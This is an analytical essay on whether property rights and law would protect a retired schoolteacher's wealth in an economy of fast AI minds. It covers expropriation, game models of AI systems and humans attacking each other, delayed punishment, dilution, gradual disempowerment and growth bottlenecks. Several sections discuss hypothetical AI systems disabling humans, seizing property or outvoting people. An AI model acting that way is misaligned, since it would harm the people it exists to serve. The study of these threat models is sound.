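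Tasmania is Assadi's clearest exception. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost many of its tools and skills. British settlers arrived around 1800, killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting, and took the land. The authorities moved the survivors to a penal settlement, where most of them died. Assadi argues that this was possible because the gap in technology was enormous and the two sides had no shared legal system, or even an authority to negotiate with. Filan pointed out that the gap between AI and humans would eventually be as large. Assadi agreed, but he expects the two to have lived under one property system for a long time by then, so his argument depends on that shared system alone.

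The Cherokees' case comes closer to testing it, because they had treaties with the United States. President Andrew Jackson's government broke the treaties and removed the Cherokees from their land in Georgia. Assadi calls this irrational as well as unjust, because it left tribes further west with no reason to trust American promises and made the Indian Wars more costly. But these consequences arose in dealings with other tribes. He does not claim that white Americans came to doubt their own land titles, as they would have if they had feared being next. They trusted the distinction between themselves and the Indians enough to go on buying and selling land.

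Filan also asked about partial expropriation. Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy was to teach the tribes modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to press them into selling the rest. Assadi told AXRP that this was economically rational, though he did not call it just. By the same standard, it could be rational for AI systems to press humans into giving up nine-tenths of what they own while respecting their right to the remainder. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose property in them. His argument is chiefly about extinction and the seizure of everything, so it could still hold if the teacher lost most of her pension.

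He puts the chance of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10 per cent if the world follows his advice, and at perhaps double that if it does not. He gives the same 5–10 per cent range for a software intelligence explosion. The two estimates are for different events, although a sudden takeoff accounts for much of the danger he has in mind.

Assadi had less to say about how expropriation might spread. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to take human property, and that if one started, the others would have less reason to hold back. Caplan used the same figure for each generation of ems. If 140 AI systems acted independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one would start. Assadi found the possibility "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AI systems might police one another, since each theft would endanger the property system they all used.

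### Trade as a reason not to attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*), also recommend property rights for AI, but for a different reason. They expect the profits of trade to bring peace. They start from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner gains by shutting it down or retraining it, and the AI gains by preventing this. They model the situation as a game between "humans" and "AIs", each treated as a single player. Attacking means permanently disabling the other side. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

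| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for this result.

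A promise not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Humans also cannot rely on granting AI systems a right not to be deleted. Such a right is a gift, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it, and AI systems would know this. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the ordinary rights that companies have. With contract rights, an AI could agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other did not deliver. With property rights, it could keep what it earned. If it could not sue for damage, humans could extort its earnings by threatening to destroy it.

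Each such bargain is small enough for a court to enforce, and the parties can make another afterwards. In the model, a completed bargain gives each side 3, so after 1,667 bargains each has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, however, because a party that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. With these payoffs, a party that expects 1,667 bargains should choose peace only if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other side will. If it expects 2,000, it need only think the other side is more likely than not to choose peace. Salib and Goldstein see law as a public signal that could give both sides this confidence.

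They leave discounting out of the model and say that adding it would generally just require more bargains. That is too optimistic. If *δ* is the weight a party gives to a payoff one bargain later, an endless series of bargains is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. A party that discounts by more than 0.06 per cent between bargains will prefer to attack, however many bargains lie ahead.

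For an AI that discounts at 5 per cent a year, 0.06 per cent corresponds to about four days of its own time. Running at human speed, it would need a bargain every four days, but at 1,000x it would need one every six minutes of human time. Humanity could meet that rate, since billions of people can trade at once. The payoffs are invented, but the relationship does not depend on them. Human work arrives at a certain rate per calendar year, so an impatient AI has less reason to wait for it the faster the AI thinks.

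The model also depends on AI systems wanting human work. Salib and Goldstein say that once AI systems have bought the resources they want, the rights will keep humans safe only if human labour is still valuable. They think it could be, even if AI is better at every task. If computer chips are the scarce resource, an AI may do better to hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. If energy is scarce, hiring people is wasteful because they need energy to live, and the AI would rather take the power stations. Assadi's argument does not depend on human labour staying valuable, and Assadi expects humans to end up living only on income from what they own. The teacher has retired, so the trade model gives her little direct protection. She has to hope that the fear of being next, or the trade in other people's labour, will protect her too.

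Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that an AI would have little to lose by attacking if its weapons worked too quickly for humans to respond. They would deny AI systems a right to improve themselves, partly because AI might improve so quickly that humans would doubt the bargain could last.

### When punishment comes late

Shared law deters theft only if a thief expects to lose by it, and a loss in the distant future may not count for much. Let *G* be the thief's gain, *L* the penalty and *q* the chance of having to pay it. Let *ρ* be the rate at which the thief discounts each year of machine time, *s* the speed-up, and *D* the delay in calendar years. The theft is not worth committing if

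*q* × *L* × e^(−*ρsD*) > *G*

The exponential term is the share of its weight that the penalty keeps. With *ρ* at 5 per cent, it takes these values:

| Speed-up | After one day | After one week | After one month | After three months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | over 99% | 99% | 96% | 88% | 61% |
| 100x | 99% | 91% | 66% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 1,000x | 87% | 38% | 1.6% | 0.0004% | practically nil |

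At 1,000x speed, a penalty of three times the gain would have to come within eight days to deter even a thief who was certain to be caught, but the teacher's judgment took a year.

Slow detection has the same effect where people rely on reputation rather than courts. In Salib and Goldstein's game, two parties trade repeatedly without enforceable contracts. Each gets 3 from an honest exchange, a cheat gets 5, and both get 1 if trade stops. If the victim notices at once and never trades again, a reasonably patient party does better by being honest. If the victim takes time to notice, the cheat collects 5 in every round until then. Honesty is then the better choice only if a party values a payoff at the end of the delay at least half as much as an immediate one. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed that discounts at 5 per cent, the victim must notice within five days.

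These calculations are illustrations, and they depend heavily on the discount rate. Nobody knows how a fast mind would value its future. If it discounted money only because it could invest it, the right rate would be the return on investment. In Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, that is about 0.8 per cent per year of machine time. A fine paid three months late would then count for an eighth as much as one paid immediately. A court could offset the delay by adding interest at the same rate, or by ordering the thief to return the shares with everything they had earned.

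If the thief discounts in human time, the effect disappears. At 5 per cent per calendar year, a penalty three months away keeps 99 per cent of its weight, whatever the thief's thinking speed. A human employer who orders fast software to take the teacher's shares would probably think this way, and so might an AI with a fixed goal and no impatience. A delay could still help either of them, because it leaves time to sell the shares and put the money out of reach, which lowers *q*. Many of Hanson's ems are copies that last only a few hours. A human court could not punish such a copy in time, so it would have to pursue the copy's owner or the mind it came from.

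Fast enforcement avoids the problem. If judges who also ran at 1,000x ruled after one year of machine time, the teacher would have her judgment in under nine hours and the penalty would keep 95 per cent of its weight. Fast trading partners could punish a thief even sooner by refusing to deal with him, but they would have to be willing, and the teacher cannot return the favour. The United States failed to keep settlers off Cherokee land despite its treaties, which Assadi attributes to racist ideology as well as a shortage of police. Fast judges and traders would have a selfish reason to act for her only if they thought that a thief who got away with taking her shares might take theirs.

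## The argument that humans would lose their share without any theft

Even if courts protected all of the schoolteacher's shares, her part of the world's wealth could shrink to almost nothing if the rest of the economy outgrew her holdings. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, expects this to happen to humanity as a whole. The essay's address on his blog dates it to May 2024, but others cite it as a 2025 work, probably because he later reposted it on the forum LessWrong.

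Millidge thinks humans' share would shrink even if they owned all the capital when AI took over the work, nobody used violence, and the law held.

### Why owners might not keep up

Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland. Factories, canals and railways then offered higher returns and could expand much faster than farms, so industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital in the same way. These might include AI systems, computing power or things nobody has thought of yet, and the people who own most of today's capital might not own most of what replaces it.

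Buying a little of everything through an index fund would not fully protect the teacher's share of wealth, because index funds mostly hold large, established companies, while in an economic upheaval most of the growth comes from new ones. Even today, no fund can buy a piece of every start-up in Silicon Valley. Some of the best new firms also need very little outside money. Many industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and then grew by reinvesting the profits. If firms run by AI systems did the same, the teacher could not buy into them.

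Owners also find it hard to charge newcomers the full value of what they lend or rent. Landlords could take nearly everything a tenant farmer produced above his needs, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. It was harder for them to judge what land was worth to a factory owner. Suppose a landlord thinks a riverside field is worth £100 a year as pasture, while an industrialist knows it is worth £1,000 as the site of a mill. If they settle on £200, the industrialist gains £800 a year, which he can invest. An AI system that borrowed from humans would often have better information than its lenders about what it could earn with the money.

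Finally, managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and a shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. Managers who thought much faster than shareholders would make this problem worse. Millidge suspects that humans could lose practical control of the economy well before they lost majority ownership.

### How fast a small leak adds up

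Millidge argues that even a 1 per cent leak to newcomers in each "round" of the economy would eventually dilute the original owners almost completely. If their share of all wealth falls by 1 per cent per round, 0.99ⁿ of that share is left after *n* rounds, or half after 69. Losing half takes 69 years if a round lasts a year, but 16 months if it lasts a week. Millidge does not say how long a round would last, only that faster growth would shorten it.

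The result depends on what leaks. The 69-round figure assumes that newcomers gain 1 per cent of the owners' entire share each time. But most of Millidge's examples are about newcomers capturing part of the *new* value, and in that case the owners lose share only as fast as the economy grows. Let *ℓ* be the fraction of the gains on their capital that the owners fail to keep, and suppose newcomers keep all of their own gains. While the economy doubles *d* times, the owners' wealth doubles only (1 − *ℓ*)*d* times, so their share falls to

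2^(−*ℓd*)

of what it was. It halves whenever the economy has doubled 1/*ℓ* times.

| Part of new gains that leaks | Doublings until the share halves | If the economy doubles every 15 years | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1,500 years | 100 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 10 | 150 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| 50% | 2 | 30 years | 2 years | 2 months |

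On this reading, a 1 per cent leak is close to harmless. It would halve the owners' share only after they had become more than 10²⁹ times richer, and the economy would surely hit physical limits long before then. Millidge's argument works only if the leak is large. He thinks it is, guessing that incumbents capture less than half of the value in today's economy, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. A 50 per cent leak would dilute humans as quickly as the teacher was diluted when her shares doubled only half as often as the economy.

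Thinking speed is not in the formula, so it matters only if it makes the economy grow faster or helps newcomers and managers keep more of the gains. Millidge expects the change to take many decades or even centuries, because AI systems will need energy, computers and new infrastructure. He also thinks most people could live much better than they do now, just as a modestly rich person with a country house today is probably better off than a powerful lord was several hundred years ago.

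### Testing the comparison with aristocrats

The landed aristocracy is Millidge's main evidence that owners can fail to keep up. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Industry was about to need enormous investments, which they were extremely well placed to make. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or irrelevant, even in many countries that had no political revolution.

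Some readers objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich. Another replied that only a small fraction of the old landowning class survives, and cited an estimate that eighteenth-century Europe had 3–4 million nobles in a population of 170–190 million. But the heirs could be rich even if the aristocracy's share of wealth and power fell, as Millidge claims, and the estimate counts people with titles without measuring what they owned. A proper test would compare the wealth of landed families before and after industrialisation, and separate the effect of growth elsewhere in the economy from the effects of taxes, revolutions and extravagant heirs. One reader asked for roughly this breakdown, but Millidge does not provide it, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

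A bigger weakness in the comparison is that aristocrats did not own the industrialists. Another reader asked what would happen if people learned to build AI systems that reliably served their owners. It would be like an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with 80 per cent of the capital also had the complete loyalty of 80 per cent of the industrialists and workers. The aristocrats would lose almost none of their share. Christiano makes a related point in *machine intelligence and capital*: unlike people, machines can belong to whoever produces them, although he notes the objection that an owner's control over what they produce may be imperfect.

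So Millidge's argument applies mainly to AI systems that can keep what they earn, or that serve their owners badly. He seems to agree, since his remedy is to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. Assadi's proposal to let AI systems own property is nearly the opposite. If both are right, following Assadi's advice would protect people from theft but dilute their share faster.

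### Why some owners might keep everything

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the owners of capital to do extremely well. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A third hammer adds little when people have only two hands, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. But if robots can do all the work, they can supply the hands for every extra hammer, and capital's share rises towards 100 per cent.

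Trammell and Patel also respond to Millidge's point about newcomers. New fortunes displace old ones today partly because founders and early employees own much of a young company. They expect this to end "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, especially those who saved most, or to their heirs.

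This would keep the world's wealth in human hands, but probably not in the teacher's. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent owned no stock in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, typically their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or computers. Even people with shares may miss the fastest growth, because small investors can rarely buy into private firms. Those firms held 19 per cent of American corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

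*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a milder version of the same future, in which everyone has an equally good AI adviser and earns the same return, so each person keeps the share they had before AI. Trammell and Patel think equal returns are unlikely. Even equal returns would not be enough to preserve everyone's share, because the leakage formula also applies to spending. If the teacher spends a tenth of her returns while richer owners reinvest all of theirs, her share halves relative to theirs with every ten doublings of their wealth. Very fast growth would slow this decline, since her living costs would soon be a tiny fraction of her returns, unless the prices of the things she needed rose just as fast.

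Automation may never be complete. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an economist's reply, calls an economy with no role for labour a "knife-edge" and warns that taxing capital would hurt workers before then. It also points out that AI capital loses value quickly as better models appear, which would make it a risky inheritance. Trammell himself has since qualified the premise in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* Some goods, such as live concerts, are valuable partly because humans provide them, so people might still earn something even if robots could play the same music.

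All this assumes that legal titles survive. In an online argument over whether shares in AI companies could one day entitle their holders to galaxies, sceptics found it absurd that a vastly superior intelligence would consult a share register. One reply was that companies already train AI systems to follow written rules, including national law, and that nobody would have time to replace the existing order during a rapid transition. A sceptic answered that the executives and engineers who wrote those rules could influence them directly at the critical moment, but most shareholders could not. Even a participant who defended the idea as possible put the probability that the AI would not care about property rights at more than 90 per cent.

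### States and markets that no longer need people

The law that protects the teacher depends on the state having reasons to serve her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many of these reasons come from the state's need for its people, and not only from elections. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and any of these people can refuse. Markets serve people for a similar reason. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent of output, so firms mostly make what people want.

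If AI systems do the work, staff the offices and guard the streets, these pressures weaken even if no one plots against humans. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income, so they don't depend on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Using the state to make up for lost wages could make the problem worse, because citizens would then rely for income on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

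"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, or if supply chains for human goods closed because people had become too small a part of the market.

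*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated, because a small fraction of humans would still own capital and draw a large income from it. This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would become economically powerless. But it does not show that everyone else would keep any economic power, and the owners' income would be secure only while the state kept enforcing their property rights.

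Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about the state too. They argue that people can draw power from their ability to destroy as well as from their role in production, and that they might keep some of this destructive power after their labour had lost its value. They also think a democracy could redistribute more easily after full automation, because it would no longer have to reward hard work. Both points depend on people keeping enough power to influence the state. An AI-run police force that could predict and stop every protest, which Kulveit and colleagues consider possible, would remove much of that power.

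### Losing property to a lawful tax

A government could also take the teacher's property through a tax that applied to everyone equally. In an online discussion of property rights under AI, one participant imagined AI systems that were radical Georgists, supporters of the economist Henry George's proposal to tax the value of land. He said the site of his flat could hold several hundred server racks, and he could not pay a tax based on what it would earn as a data centre. He added that the AI systems might even tax atoms, since the carbon in his body earned nothing for the AI economy.

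The first reply was that he should own an index fund. Its value would rise with the economy, probably faster than his land tax, and he would not have to produce anything. Whether this works depends on Millidge's leak. Suppose the teacher's land tax starts at 1 per cent of her pension income and rises in line with the economy. If her pension keeps pace, the tax stays at 1 per cent. If half of her gains leak away, the tax exceeds her whole income after the economy has doubled 14 times, which takes 14 months in Hanson's economy, even though her pension has grown to 128 times its original size.

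Without the tax, owning the land would have protected her, because its value would have risen with the economy. She could also move somewhere cheaper. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and that land and other natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income. They expect that share to stay low for a long time but to approach 100 per cent if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world, which would leave no cheap pasture.

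Shares are harder to tax than land because investors can put new money elsewhere. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at 5 per cent interest, but within a year at 100 per cent. Fast growth would therefore help owners of movable wealth escape a national tax, though not a worldwide one.

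The participant with the flat did not expect to escape. He pictured 8 trillion working AI systems outvoting 8 billion idle humans, and thought the AI systems would gain by setting taxes high enough to drive humans out. His opponent replied, much as Assadi does, that any AI system that joined in could be the next victim. The first participant asked how cautious and specialised the AI systems would have to be for this argument to hold, but got no precise answer.

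Humans could lose most of their share by being outnumbered, even if the AI majority meant well. *Superintelligence 17*, part of a discussion guide, summarises Bostrom's view that humans who own capital would become very wealthy if the law protected property strongly. But if every new mind received resources from a common pool, minds that copied themselves would multiply until each mind's share was very small. An equal dividend for 8 billion humans and 8 trillion AI systems would give humans together about 0.1 per cent of the total.

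### Whether dilution deserves the name expropriation

One answer is that a falling share is plainly not expropriation, because the owners consented to every transaction and most of them became richer. If it were, mill owners would have expropriated the aristocracy by building mills, and every successful start-up would rob the shareholders of older firms. One reader of Millidge's essay argued that peaceful disempowerment need not even be bad, since AI systems might deserve to inherit the future as human children do. Another reader asked him whether, in that case, he would give away everything he owned.

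The other answer is that property matters because of what it lets people do. After heavy dilution, the teacher might afford far more machine-made goods than before and still have too little to compete for land, energy or political influence. If housing prices rise with the economy, she may lose her home as surely as if someone had taken it. Her shares in companies she can neither understand nor control may be worth little more than the income their managers choose to pay her.

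It seems reasonable to call a loss expropriation if somebody caused it by changing or breaking the rules, and dilution otherwise. By that test, growth elsewhere only dilutes the teacher's share, however far behind it leaves her. A land tax that an AI majority sets to drive humans out is expropriation, even if the legislature follows every procedure. Managers who divert profits are stealing, though a human shareholder might never find out. The teacher needs a court or a constitution that can stop expropriation, but for dilution she needs better investments or a government willing to share the gains with her.

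## The argument that physical and legal delays keep change slow

The dangers described so far depend on the assumption that fast minds could change a great deal within one calendar year. Sceptics reply that thinking is only one step in building a power station, testing a drug or passing a law, and that the other steps would take about as long as they do now. Concrete takes time to set, ships take weeks to cross an ocean, and officials have to grant permits. If steps like these cause most of the delay, the schoolteacher may have years to notice a threat and respond, however fast her opponents think.

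### What faster thinking leaves unchanged

Suppose a company needs 1,000 days to open a factory, with 900 spent on design, negotiation and paperwork, and 100 on pouring concrete and installing machines. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would finish the first part in less than a day, but the physical work would still take 100 days. The whole project would take almost 101 days, making it only about ten times faster.

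Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work speeds up *s* times and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that speeds up | Thinking at 10x | Thinking at 1,000x | Thinking at 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.9x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 91x | 100x |
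| 99.9% | 9.9x | 500x | 999x |

The overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the minds are. In the factory example, a company that already had 1,000x minds would save fifty days by halving the construction work, far more than it would save by buying faster minds.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but fast minds would presumably try to change the list. They might run ten tests side by side instead of one after another, or choose a design that needs less concrete. There is clearly some room for this even now. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

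### The quarrel over monthly doubling

Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every month requires factories to produce more factories with very little delay. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson starts from a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. It could copy itself in a week if it could make the other half as quickly, or in five weeks if the other half took ten times as long. He concludes that today's manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months. His other estimate, based on the past jumps to farming and industry, gives a doubling time of a week to a month.

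But a printer needs more than its own parts. Somebody has to mine and refine the metal, generate the electricity and put up the building. Caplan objected that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, and that zoning alone could slow it. He expected Hanson to answer that the em economy would start wherever the rules were friendliest, but he thought even the friendliest governments had plenty of rules, especially against technologies that threaten people in power. Natural resources and good locations would also run short. And if ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed.

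Hanson replied that a sceptic could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed the start of both eras, but people eventually overcame them. He saw a strong motive for overcoming them again, since a city or nation that did so might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that ems, if they came, would bring monthly doubling. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he accepts that an em economy would grow much faster than today's, but by this he means a few extra percentage points a year.

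Hanson's precedents show that obstacles can be overcome, but not that this happens quickly. Farming and industry took generations to spread, whereas his whole em era lasts a year or two. Faster growth also means that each delay forgoes more output. During a six-month planning inquiry, today's economy grows by about 2 per cent, while one that doubled every month would grow 64-fold. That supports Hanson's case by giving people an enormous incentive to abolish the inquiry, but it also supports Caplan's, because monthly doubling could hardly happen while many such inquiries remained.

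### How quickly factories could copy themselves

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to measure the physical bottlenecks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and a longer series called *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. For example, steelmakers buy ore, coal and electricity, and machine builders buy steel. Binder also accounts for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work with 2017 production methods.

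Each row of this table adds one more cost to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with round-the-clock staffing and realistic stoppages | Doubling time with no stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, with all output reinvested | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and replacement of fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
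| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Consumption of part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

If Binder is right that such an economy could double in about a year, Hanson's estimate of monthly doubling is about ten times too fast, and Caplan's estimate of a few extra percentage points of growth a year, which would give a doubling time of around nine years, is about ten times too slow.

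Today's economy could not start at that pace, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

Binder is less sure about computer chips. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that the most advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because they are very complex to make and production takes a long time to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that building extra capacity could make up for long lead times. But he had not investigated chips in detail, and acknowledged that his model might hide a chip bottleneck by grouping chips into a larger industry. He also assumes that replacing a worker takes roughly as much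 computing as a human brain does, and estimates of that amount vary by a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times more than he assumes, the 11 months in the second row become 18.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder shows why delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose an economy reinvests everything, and its capital would grow at a rate *a* if new factories worked as soon as someone paid for them. If they start working only after a delay *τ*, the economy grows at a lower rate *g*, where

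*g* = *a* × e^(−*gτ*)

The exponential term appears because the factories that open today were paid for by an earlier, smaller economy. To keep a given doubling time despite the delay, capital must be 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) times as productive as it would need to be without the delay.

| Delay before new capital works | To double every 15 years | To double every year | To double every month |
|---|---|---|---|
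| 1 month | 1.004 times | 1.06 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.02 times | 1.4 times | 64 times |
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 4 times | 17 million times |

This is a precise version of Caplan's argument about accelerating bottlenecks. A six-month delay barely affects today's economy and would be a nuisance in one that doubled every year, but it would practically rule out doubling every month. Hanson's forecast therefore depends on factories being built in weeks.

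Binder thinks existing technology could allow doubling in less than a year if robot firms chose their methods afresh. They could do without offices, build cheap machines that wear out sooner, and return to some methods from 1947, which used more labour and less equipment. He estimates that these changes would cut the doubling time to four to eight months. An engineer who commented on the series got about five weeks, close to Hanson's figure, by assuming everything was made about five times smaller, since most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. The engineer called his own analysis much cruder than Binder's. Binder leaves new inventions out of all these figures, though they could speed up growth further.

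### Permission and habit

Binder's four-to-eight-month estimate also assumes that regulators take no time. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, which introduces an interview with him, describes roughly yearly doubling as possible even under "heavy regulation". His earlier calculations give this some support. If money spent on buildings sat idle for two years on average, and money spent on equipment for six months, the economy could still double in about 18 months, before allowing for consumption or costlier mining. But this treats regulation only as a delay, when regulators can also refuse to approve a project.

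Binder expects refusals to be temporary. If one American state banned the robots, the builders would move to a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. This is a good reason to doubt that every government would refuse forever, but a weaker reason to expect quick approval, and Binder himself says that regulation will undoubtedly slow things down.

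Even a technology that everyone permits can take decades to change an economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and the slow process in which people, firms and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the economic effects to take decades even if invention becomes arbitrarily fast.

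Proponents of this argument cite electricity as one of their main precedents. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. The large gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Each industry had to learn how to do this by experiment.

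Testing is another slow step. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took them more than two decades because they could not let an unsafe car practise freely on public roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra divides this limit into two parts. Developers have to wait for real failures to learn from, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

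Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is less convincing. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. A fast and careful mind might have caught that mistake without waiting for results from patients.

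*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI could not remove the physical and legal limits on the speed of change by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

Binder thinks an AI that could do any job would arrive less like railways or cars than like a supply of skilled workers, whom a firm can employ without redesigning itself. He also notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned that comparison. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Personal computers had also cost far more to try. The usage figures are now more than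 two years old, and some workplaces, such as OpenAI's, use AI much more heavily.

Neither side's evidence comes from the world Hanson describes. Narayanan and Kapoor write about AI that people still control, and they decline to predict what comes after it. If they are right, the teacher has decades to prepare before machines do most of the work. But a firm that had never employed a human would have no old habits to unlearn, so their precedents are much weaker evidence of how fast things would move after that.

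### Wealth that consists of records

Shares, bank deposits, land titles and digital tokens are records of who is entitled to what, and someone can transfer them without building or moving anything. So even if Caplan is right about growth, a slow economy would not by itself protect the teacher's pension.

Suppose stealing a factory and stealing shares each take 100 days of planning at human speed. The factory thieves then need ten more days to put their own guards and staff inside, while the share thieves need one minute to alter the register. If planning runs 1,000 times faster, stealing the factory takes just over ten days and stealing the shares takes less than two and a half hours. By Amdahl's law, the share theft gains far more because almost all the work of stealing a record speeds up.

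The factory is also easier to get back than the shares. The gang needs fuel, spare parts and an open road every day, and each of these gives somebody a chance to notice or refuse. If a court takes a year to rule, the factory will probably still be there. In that time, the shares could change hands more than 31 million times if each holder resold them after one second, which is about 17 minutes to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. Many legal systems also protect a buyer who paid a fair price and knew nothing of the theft, so the court might have to choose between the teacher and an innocent buyer.

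The teacher's house falls somewhere in between. A forger might alter the land registry as quickly as a share register, but she lives in the house, and somebody would have to come and remove her. People whose main asset is their home may in this respect be safer than people with large share portfolios.

Defenders of the slow view can reply that an ownership record is useful only if people act on it. Suppose the thief's name is now in the share register of an electricity company. To profit, he needs directors who follow his instructions, customers who pay their bills, and courts and police who will act against anyone who refuses. If a judge voids the transfer, a clerk can restore last week's copy of the register, leaving the thief with nothing he can use. Nobody has to trace 31 million sales one by one, although the latest buyers would lose what they paid.

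This reply is weaker if the thief has already spent the money. If he sold the shares and bought computing time, he may have used it all by evening, and no court can return it. The court also needs to know what the register showed before the theft. If the thief altered every electronic copy, the teacher's best evidence may be a paper statement. Tokens that can be moved only with a secret key may have no registrar to restore them, so a court would have to find the holder and compel him to return them.

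Fast minds that traded mainly with one another might also go on accepting a disputed record as payment, even if a human court rejected it. The police could cut off the electricity these minds need and seize the computers they run on. But the police would have to obey the court, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state run by AI systems might no longer have much reason to serve people like the teacher.

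Legal delays protect the teacher less well than physical ones. A thief has to wait for concrete to set but can ignore permits, while she has to follow legal procedure. Suppose her year-long lawsuit consists of 300 days of reading and drafting and 65 days of hearings and notice periods. A lawyer running at 1,000 times human speed would cut it to about 65 days, which is less than six times faster, while the theft of her shares took an afternoon.

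Legal delays are more useful against people who obey the law. If a legislature has to debate a wealth tax for two years, a pension holder has time to object or move her money. If builders have to wait for permits, her share of the economy shrinks more slowly. A law could also delay share transfers by several days, which would give her pension some of the protection that a factory has because it is hard to move.

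## Whether the danger grows with machine time or human time

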